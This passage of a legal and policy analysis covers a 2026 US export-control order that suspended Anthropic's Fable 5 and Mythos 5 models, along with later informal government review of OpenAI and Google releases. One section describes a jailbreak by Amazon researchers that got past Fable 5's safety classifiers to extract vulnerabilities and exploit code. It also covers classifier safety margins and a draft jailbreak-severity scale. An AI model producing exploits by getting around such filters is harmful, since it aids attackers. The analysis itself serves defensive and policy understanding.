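The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could have blocked connections from other countries, but that wouldn't have distinguished a French student in Boston from an American one. Payment cards and company email addresses don't show citizenship either. The export regulations also treat permanent residents as citizens, so Anthropic would have had to check immigration status as well as passports.

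The order took effect immediately, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Under the export statute, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic later said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Leaving the models on for Americans would therefore have meant knowingly risking violations with every foreign user it failed to identify.

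This explanation is convincing for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but less complete for Mythos 5, which had few users, all at organisations Anthropic had vetted. With a few days' notice, those organisations could probably have told Anthropic which of their staff were citizens or permanent residents. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But Anthropic had good reason to choose the safest option, because it had only 90 minutes to respond and faced a threat of prosecution.

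In the second letter, Lutnick avoided this problem by replacing the nationality rule with a list of approved organisations, whose foreign employees could use Mythos 5 like their colleagues. Anthropic had run Glasswing with such a list from the start, but the government controlled this one.

The shutdown also cut off people the government had no reason to worry about. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access as well, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that banning them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

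### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic set the classifiers that filter Fable 5's traffic to block clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find a vulnerability. It also blocked many probably harmless requests as what it calls a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only those. Anthropic worries most about a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, and no tester had found one for Fable 5.

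Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code.

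David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. If Reuters' source is right that the administration first contacted Anthropic that same Friday, the company had at most a few hours to examine the finding before the letter came.

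Anthropic has the better evidence on what the researchers extracted. It named the models that could do the same, and the 80 specialists supported it on the general point, while the government has published no test results. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Haiku 4.5 has little hacking ability beyond those tasks, while Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos behind its filters. A trick that works for an easy flaw might therefore work for a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but officials who had just heard about it could not have known that.

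In *Who pulls the plug*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that Anthropic could not call its model uniquely dangerous and also claim that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The two claims are compatible if the danger lies in the underlying model and the filters mostly work. But the company's case then depends entirely on the filters, and Anthropic thinks nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

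Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", in answer to a question about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, but when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new filters and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the filters whose failure supposedly justified the order, though they may still have thought this particular gap serious.

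Part of the trouble was that neither side had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools already offer;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily someone else could learn the technique.

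By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. The government might have scored it higher on the second, but the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about. However, the scale has no threshold at which a government should act, and the companies drafting it also sell the models or access to them.

### The letter's legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Most American products need no licence for most destinations. BIS can require one by adding a product to a public control list or by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect for the exports it describes as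 soon as the company receives it. BIS used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, and often followed them with public rules.

Lutnick used the power in section 744.22(b) of the regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That section lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because of a military-intelligence risk. Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter became public, described is-informed letters as a tool against weapons of mass destruction. Sections 744.2 to 744.4, on nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, do give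 BIS the same power, but Lutnick did not rely on them.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he did. The reports differ because he stated the kind of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that the risk was real.

Section 744.22 is narrower than the order. It concerns military-intelligence bodies in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick required a licence for everyone who wasn't American, including Britons and Canadians. Commerce could reply that the section covers the risk of diversion, and that anyone with an account could pass a working exploit to a Russian officer. That argument is somewhat persuasive because Anthropic could not tell who its users were. But the same reasoning would let BIS ban any useful export to any country, which would make the regulation's list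 of countries nearly meaningless.

Lutnick's second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the statute, which lets Commerce set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The statute expressly allows an interim control to be a notice to one person, but the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this required process. Kessler later testified that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. His answer is fair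 for an ordinary is-informed letter under section 744.22, but it looks weak for the interim control, because identifying the technology comes first under the statute.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law has long covered knowledge as well as goods. If an American engineer shows a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in California, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, for instance by letting the colleague inspect it or by explaining it. Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports, so the order also applied to people inside the United States.

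Fable 5 stays on Anthropic's servers, and customers receive only its answers. Whether the order was lawful depends largely on which of three things counts as the export.

| What the foreigner receives | Example | How well the present rules cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | An Anthropic engineer on a work visa opens the model's files | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| A particular answer | A user abroad gets instructions for building or running a controlled product | Possibly, but the letter named no such product |
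| Use of the model | A Canadian programmer asks for help with an app | Poorly |

The last row covers nearly everyone the order affected. BIS had concluded in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export so long as the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

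Commerce's best argument is probably that enough access to a model amounts to a copy, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this, which is known as distillation. But almost no customers do it, and the chance of imitating a model from its answers shouldn't count as a release if the chance of reconstructing a program from its object code doesn't.

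Rozenshtein suggested that Commerce could treat dangerous answers themselves as exports, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. A working exploit might qualify if it helped someone run controlled hacking software, but a recipe or a sales letter would not. This theory could justify an order to block certain answers to foreigners, much as Anthropic's filters already did for everyone.

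Congress has also acted as if current law doesn't cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, and in June it was still pending. Members may only have wanted to remove doubt about the current law. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026). He argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible release first and argue about the technical merits later. His point about caution explains why officials would want the power, but it doesn't show that Congress has given it to them.

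Anthropic had a further defence, because the regulations don't apply to software that a company has published, which roughly means made available to anyone who wants it, and Fable 5 was on general sale. Commerce could have replied that Anthropic had never published the model's weights or code. But it would have had to insist that access to a model is different from having the model, which would have undermined its claim that access was an export.

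In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, on the control list. The rule left out open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, calling it a burden on innovation. Some lawyers therefore describe the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it as unenforced. Officials probably announced the repeal and stopped enforcement without finishing the formal steps. Either way, the rule would not have produced the June shutdown, because it controlled copies of the weights and left customers free to send questions to a model in the United States.

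As the rules are currently written, Commerce had a good case for stopping foreign employees from handling the weights, but a weak case for stopping foreign customers from using the model.

### What a court could do about it

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful or arbitrary. ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from that act. In 2022, in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that a Chinese textile maker could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge its place on an export blacklist. The company could argue only that officials had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it failed to get the listing suspended.

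Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. But a judge would not have asked whether Lutnick's fear of the jailbreak was reasonable, which was the main point Anthropic disputed. The missing interagency process is a stronger ground for a challenge, because the statute describes that process in mandatory terms. The dispute over remote access is harder to win under this standard, since a judge might find the government's reading wrong without finding that the government violated a clear command.

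One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government over the order on 23 June in federal court in Washington, where the *Changji Esquel* decision binds judges. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other things, that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once the models came back, according to the title of a Law360 article quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

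Anthropic didn't join the suit. It did fight the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and won a ruling in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In June, however, a lawsuit could have taken months, whereas the officials who were meeting its engineers almost every day could restore its product with one letter.

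### The encryption cases

The nearest precedent is the American government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as if he were exporting a weapon. He sued in 1995. During the case, the government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules but still required a licence to put such code on the internet.

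In May 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so a licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Such rules need strict safeguards, which the licensing rules lacked. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding some applications, and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal.

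Lutnick's is-informed letter stated no test for granting a licence, set no end date, and was issued under a statute that sharply limits judicial review. If using Fable 5 is protected speech, those three faults would make the order very hard to defend in court.

That condition is doubtful. The majority in *Bernstein* stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not declare all software to be speech. Anthropic wasn't trying to publish source code, and a model's weights are billions of numbers that no human reads to learn an idea. Customers could argue that they have a right to receive the information in the answers, or to use the model in their own writing, but *Bernstein* didn't decide that. Its authority is also weak. The court withdrew the decision a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the panel could rule.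 Another appeals court held that year that source code is protected speech. But in 1996 a judge in Washington had rejected a similar challenge from Philip Karn, an engineer who could freely export a printed book of encryption code but needed a licence to export a disk with the same code.

The controls on encryption failed in practice because foreigners already had strong encryption and anyone who received a copy could send it on. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* sees this history as a sign that controls on software are hard to sustain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus making a similar point to his followers. The lesson applies well to open-weight models but poorly to Fable 5, because no customer had a copy and Anthropic could turn the model off within hours. The comparison does hold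 for the supply of substitutes. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same exploit from Kimi K2.7 that evening.

### The terms of the lifting

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for promises. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, lists three from the letter of 30 June. Anthropic would:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them;
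- work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing these models and later ones;
- inform the government of malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The detailed terms of those commitments are not public.

The same day, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised selected government partners early access to the model and its filters, and help from its engineers in testing them. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to give them its reports on attackers before publication, and to set aside staff and computing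 power for joint research. Anthropic presented much of this as a continuation of earlier cooperation. It may well have agreed to most of it without the order, but before June the government couldn't withdraw a product if the company broke a promise.

The third commitment works as a disclosure duty. It suits hacking better than California's law does, because "malicious activity" plainly includes a human criminal who uses a model to write exploits, but it is much vaguer in most other respects. On the public evidence, it has no fixed deadline, and nobody outside the talks knows whether a single suspicious account must be reported or only an attack in progress. The penalty is far heavier than California's fines, because Anthropic risks losing its best product worldwide.

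The letter lifting the controls combined access terms with disclosure requirements, which governments usually keep separate. Anthropic may offer the models to anyone it likes, but only as long as it keeps the government informed and cooperates on later releases. This gives officials a steady supply of information from the company best placed to notice misuse. But when a duty is unclear and the penalty for breaching it is huge, a company has an incentive to do whatever officials seem to want, including things that no law could require. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal before Commerce brings the controls back.

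### The five questions

The June order does far better than the Treasury meeting in April or the voluntary testing arrangement on the first four of the test's five questions.

| Question | Letter of 12 June | Letter of 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic alone, though every user felt the effect | Anthropic alone |
| What must they do, and by when? | Get a licence before any foreign person receives either model; at once and until further notice | Fix risks, cooperate on releases, report malicious activity; no public deadlines |
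| Which law gives the power? | ECRA and section 744.22(b), with serious doubt about remote use | The same law, through the threat to bring the licence requirement back |
| What happens after a refusal? | Criminal and civil penalties | New export controls |
| Who can review it? | Courts, on narrow grounds; Commerce can revise it | The same courts, if Commerce acts on the threat |

The order was clear enough for Anthropic to obey within hours, and it led the company to strengthen its filters and make promises to the government about future models. Nobody has shown that it hindered attackers, and weaker models could reportedly do the same work. But it kept defenders at Glasswing's partners from searching their code with Mythos 5 for two weeks. On the first day, an administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps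 within a few weeks. Lutnick's later letters instead cited Anthropic's progress and a new evaluation of the risk of diversion.

Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary process.

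## Requests that developers follow, and the argument over de facto licensing

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the White House's request. No order or statute required this, so OpenAI could legally have refused, but it complied and then waited for officials before going further.

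On the same day, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. That left two of the strongest American models available only to customers whose names the government had, one because of an order and the other because of a request.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

Two White House offices made the request, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office can license or fine an AI developer. But on 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also discussed the model with Lutnick, who can impose export controls. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

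The source said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and built components of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical".

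OpenAI attributed the limited launch to the government's request, but it also wrote that it was releasing the model in phases because tests cannot capture every way someone might misuse it. Altman was blunter in an X post that the Center for American Progress quotes, calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying the company had been planning an open launch. His post is better evidence than the company's explanation of what OpenAI would have done without the request.

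It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI says only that it shared their participation with the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. Altman accepts extensive safety testing but objects to "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). His objection fits Bloomberg's account better than OpenAI's.

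During the preview, CAISI tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman told CNBC that the company made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The officials may have found a weakness in the filters that OpenAI was glad to fix, or they may have asked for something it thought pointless.

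### The green light that nobody gave

On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. OpenAI announced that night that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone on Thursday 9 July. The company also said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie.

A White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

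Both accounts could be true. If OpenAI had told officials that it would wait until they had no more objections, it could reasonably call the end of their objections a green light, while the White House could still say it had issued no permission. The distinction matters legally, because a company has no refusal to appeal against if the law never required permission, but it made no difference to programmers who wanted to use GPT-5.6 on 1 July.

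The White House's account is less convincing for the launch as a whole. By Altman's account, OpenAI would have released the model to everyone in June if it alone had decided how widely to release it.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI began a phased release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Altman confirmed that the administration reviewed the model first (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He noted that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." He did not say how long the review took or whether OpenAI would have released the model over an objection. OpenAI also had its own reason to be careful, since it had rated Astra "Critical" and its policy calls for stronger safeguards before it releases such a model.

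On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public. Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would gather feedback from testers before a wide release (Arab News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the first users are cyber defenders whom Google has vetted through its Fairwind Program, and that they get the model without its usual guardrails. There is no public sign that officials asked for these limits.

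By autumn, Google was volunteering roughly what OpenAI had reluctantly accepted in June. Developers may have learned what officials want and now do it before anyone asks, or the models may have become dangerous enough that a careful company would hold them back anyway.

The government's role in choosing early users seems to have grown. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that partner lists for programmes like Glasswing would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", which does not quite answer a report about approving partners. The government has at least some involvement, since under Anthropic's October rules the company reviews applications for its top tier together with American officials.

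### The licensing argument, premise by premise

The Center for American Progress argues that these events add up to a licensing system, although no single step creates one. The argument has four premises:

1. The government can restrict a named model without notice.
2. It has done so.
3. Developers now change their releases when officials ask.
4. Developers wait for a signal from the government before a wide release.

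If all four hold, a developer needs the government's consent in practice, whatever the law says.

The government showed with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it can restrict a model without notice. Clause 3(c) of the June order doesn't limit its powers under export law, though the clause is the usual reply to this concern and the White House official cited it in July as barring any mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. They contradict its spirit, but a lawyer could defend both. A better objection is that the Commerce Department had a weak legal case for controlling the use of a hosted model, so a developer might win in court. But the company faces criminal penalties in the meantime and can get only a narrow review.

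Nobody disputes that the government has used this power, but it did not use it to punish Anthropic for launching without consent. Officials had reportedly approved Fable 5 before its release, and acted three days later because of a jailbreak. This looks more like a product recall than a licensing requirement. American regulators can order a dangerous toaster off the market even though nobody needs a licence to sell toasters. But the possibility of a recall three days after approval gives developers a strong reason to keep officials happy before and after a launch. The approval also gave Anthropic less assurance than a licence would have.

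The GPT-5.6 release is clear evidence that developers change releases when asked. The later launches are weaker evidence, because developers have their own reasons for caution. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview in April, and nobody has shown that officials asked it to. A source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic had to shut off its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of OpenAI's cooperation.

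Anthropic may have disregarded one government objection. In the spring, the White House opposed its plan to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve government users, which Anthropic denied. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Officials may have dropped their objection by then. If they had not, Anthropic went ahead despite it. The export controls that followed concerned newer models and a different complaint.

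GPT-5.6 is the only launch where outsiders can see that the developer waited until it heard from the government before going ahead. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, but that alone does not show that it waited for an answer.

### What a refusal would cost

The argument's main gap is that no developer is known to have refused a request to delay a launch, so nobody knows what would happen to one that did. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration is punishing companies that don't comply, and cites Fable 5 as evidence. If the administration is right that its letter followed Anthropic's refusal to fix or withdraw the model, one developer has refused a request and been punished, but that request concerned a supposed defect in a model already on sale.

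There may be no other refusals because officials ask for little and developers mostly agree with them, or because nobody dares to refuse. Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An adviser to several leading developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". These people have an interest in looser rules, but their account fits OpenAI's behaviour in June.

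The term "de facto licensing" fairly describes the thirteen days between GPT-5.6's limited and wide releases. It is also plausible for Astra and Argon, but unproven.

A formal licensing system would in some ways be better for developers, because it would normally have a published standard, a deadline, a written decision and a way to appeal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* notes that without such rules, companies can end up dealing with personalities and politics as much as with policy. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while a rival in which the president's family has invested releases its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But OpenAI never published its list of partners for GPT-5.6, so outsiders could not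 have checked it for favouritism.

### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have dealt for decades with officials who ask for something they could not lawfully order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered unfit for young people. In its letters, the commission thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. The distributor stopped selling the books after a police officer visited to ask what he had done about them. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court looked at the practical effect of what it called "thinly veiled threats" and held that they were unconstitutional censorship.

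The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easier on its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech if the NRA could prove it. Officials may try to persuade others of their views, but they may not threaten to use their power over one company to suppress another party's speech.

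To tell a threat from an argument, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The tone of the GPT-5.6 request points to persuasion, because nobody has publicly reported a threat. The two White House offices behind it had no regulatory power over OpenAI, but Lutnick did, and he spoke to Altman twelve days after sending his letter to Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that the limited launch was "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected a longer wait if it refused.

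A judge might not weigh these factors at all, because both cases protect speech and it is doubtful that releasing a model counts as speech. If officials demanded that a model stop criticising the president before it could go on sale, *Vullo* would be a strong precedent. The Center for American Progress worries about secret demands of this kind. But the reported reason for the GPT-5.6 request was hacking ability, and a court could treat the delay as a product safety measure.

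Without a speech claim, a company has fewer options. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only an agency's final decisions, and a request that a company may decline is not a final decision. Payday lenders ran into this problem when they sued bank regulators in 2014 for allegedly pressing banks to close their accounts, in a campaign known as Operation Choke Point. A judge dismissed their claims under the act but allowed a claim that officials had damaged their reputation and cut them off from banking without due process. She later declined to order a halt to the alleged pressure while the case continued, and the lenders settled with one of the regulators in 2019. A developer would have a weaker claim, because a request to delay a launch does not label it disreputable or cut it off from a service.

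Companies under pressure usually want to stay on good terms with officials, so suing is left to whoever lost something when the companies complied. In *Bantam Books*, the distributor gave in and the publishers sued. Lloyd's did not sue in *Vullo* either. For GPT-5.6, the plaintiff would be a customer who could not use the model.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes this kind of lawsuit difficult. Two states and five social-media users sued, claiming that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected the case six to three without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and often used their own judgement, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals or was likely to cause more.

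An excluded OpenAI customer would have better evidence on the first point, because OpenAI said publicly that it limited the launch at the government's request. The government could still cite OpenAI's safety reasons in response. Because the preview lasted only thirteen days, the customer would also have to show that the same thing was likely to happen again. A Google customer would have an even harder case, because Google says it chose to withhold Argon.

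### Whether the leading firms gain

Many critics think these arrangements help the companies they appear to restrain. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* makes this case most fully. A chokepoint is a place in a network that goods, money or information must pass through, and whoever controls it can reward friends, punish enemies and set rules for everyone else. The article argues that companies would join a voluntary scheme because the leading developers and the White House both gain from controlling who gets the newest models. Early access for trusted partners could last indefinitely. Developers also help design the framework and choose the partners, while the order gives no such role to customers or smaller competitors.

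The article appeared before the export controls, and later events have supported one half of its argument more than the other. The government did become involved in deciding who gets access, but the leading firms have not looked much like protected insiders. Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days and OpenAI had to delay a planned launch, while smaller companies with weaker models could release them freely.

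The leading firms may gain an advantage later, from experience. Altman predicted in July that the next release would be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process. A newcomer would have to learn that process from scratch, and the White House has not published it. Most newcomers also could not spare a team of engineers to spend two weeks in Washington.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers, and adds that smaller and open-source developers were largely missing from the August preview. Publishing the procedure would remove much of the biggest developers' advantage, but it would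 not reduce the cost of the engineers.

Customers who get early access can gain too. Ropes & Gray warn that the trusted-partner arrangement could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models first. Glasswing's first partners had a head start of months. For GPT-5.6 it was thirteen days, which matters to a security company but is too short to give anyone a lasting advantage.

### The case for asking

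Some people who dislike how the government reached this point still defend what it did. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told Axios that "given where things are", the administration's effort to set rules for powerful models was right for both the companies and the government. He blames the situation on the United States' failure over many years to pass the privacy, competition and transparency laws that other countries passed. On this view, an official who learns in June of a dangerous model due that month can either make a request or use a blunt measure such as export controls, and the request does less damage.

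Congress could not have acted in time. Altman told Axios that he had expected it to establish a basic framework after he first testified in 2023, and it still hadn't done so three years later. The request to OpenAI delayed a launch by less than two weeks and let government staff test the model before its public release. OpenAI could still sell its older models.

A commentator at Semafor also defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can certify an AI model as safe. He says the real use of early access is to give the American government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a coherent reason to show a model to the NSA first, but not to keep the procedure secret.

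The need for speed also does not explain why officials were so badly prepared. Saif Khan, another former Biden adviser, told Politico that the administration had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts it needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. He also said that it had brought new releases almost to a standstill. That now looks exaggerated, since GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were both on general sale within two weeks of PYMNTS relaying his remarks. His criticism of staffing also has support on the right. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that the government had sidelined and underfunded CAISI and CISA. Axios put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, and the Associated Press put it at $10 million. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that the centre needs $84 million a year to do the work assigned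 to it in Trump's AI action plan.

OpenAI opposes some forms of review but not all. In June it wrote that a government access process like the one for GPT-5.6 should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. But according to Just Security, an OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted CAISI to run them. OpenAI would apparently accept a legal duty to be tested if the rules were clear and officials did not choose its customers. A mandatory test would also apply to its competitors, and a large company can bear the cost more easily than a small one.

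David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had the opposite worry, that a voluntary review would slowly become compulsory. After Trump signed the June order, Sacks was satisfied that this would not happen. In NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he calls the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. But developers can avoid a delay only if they hand over a nearly finished model a month before launch and officials raise no objections. Within four weeks, officials had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which supports his original worry more than his later confidence.

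Ropes & Gray describes how a voluntary scheme can become effectively mandatory without any threat. Once most large developers join, people expect any careful company to do the same. A developer that stays out faces informal pressure and risks its reputation. If one of its models causes harm, the victims' lawyers will ask why it skipped a review that its competitors accepted.

The White House accord of September, a separate voluntary scheme, became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the six signatories and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The deadlines are not legally binding, but the White House will be able to identify the specific commitment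 a company fails to meet.

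## Other powers to compel a developer

On 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened that if it refused, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to do that work on the Pentagon's terms.

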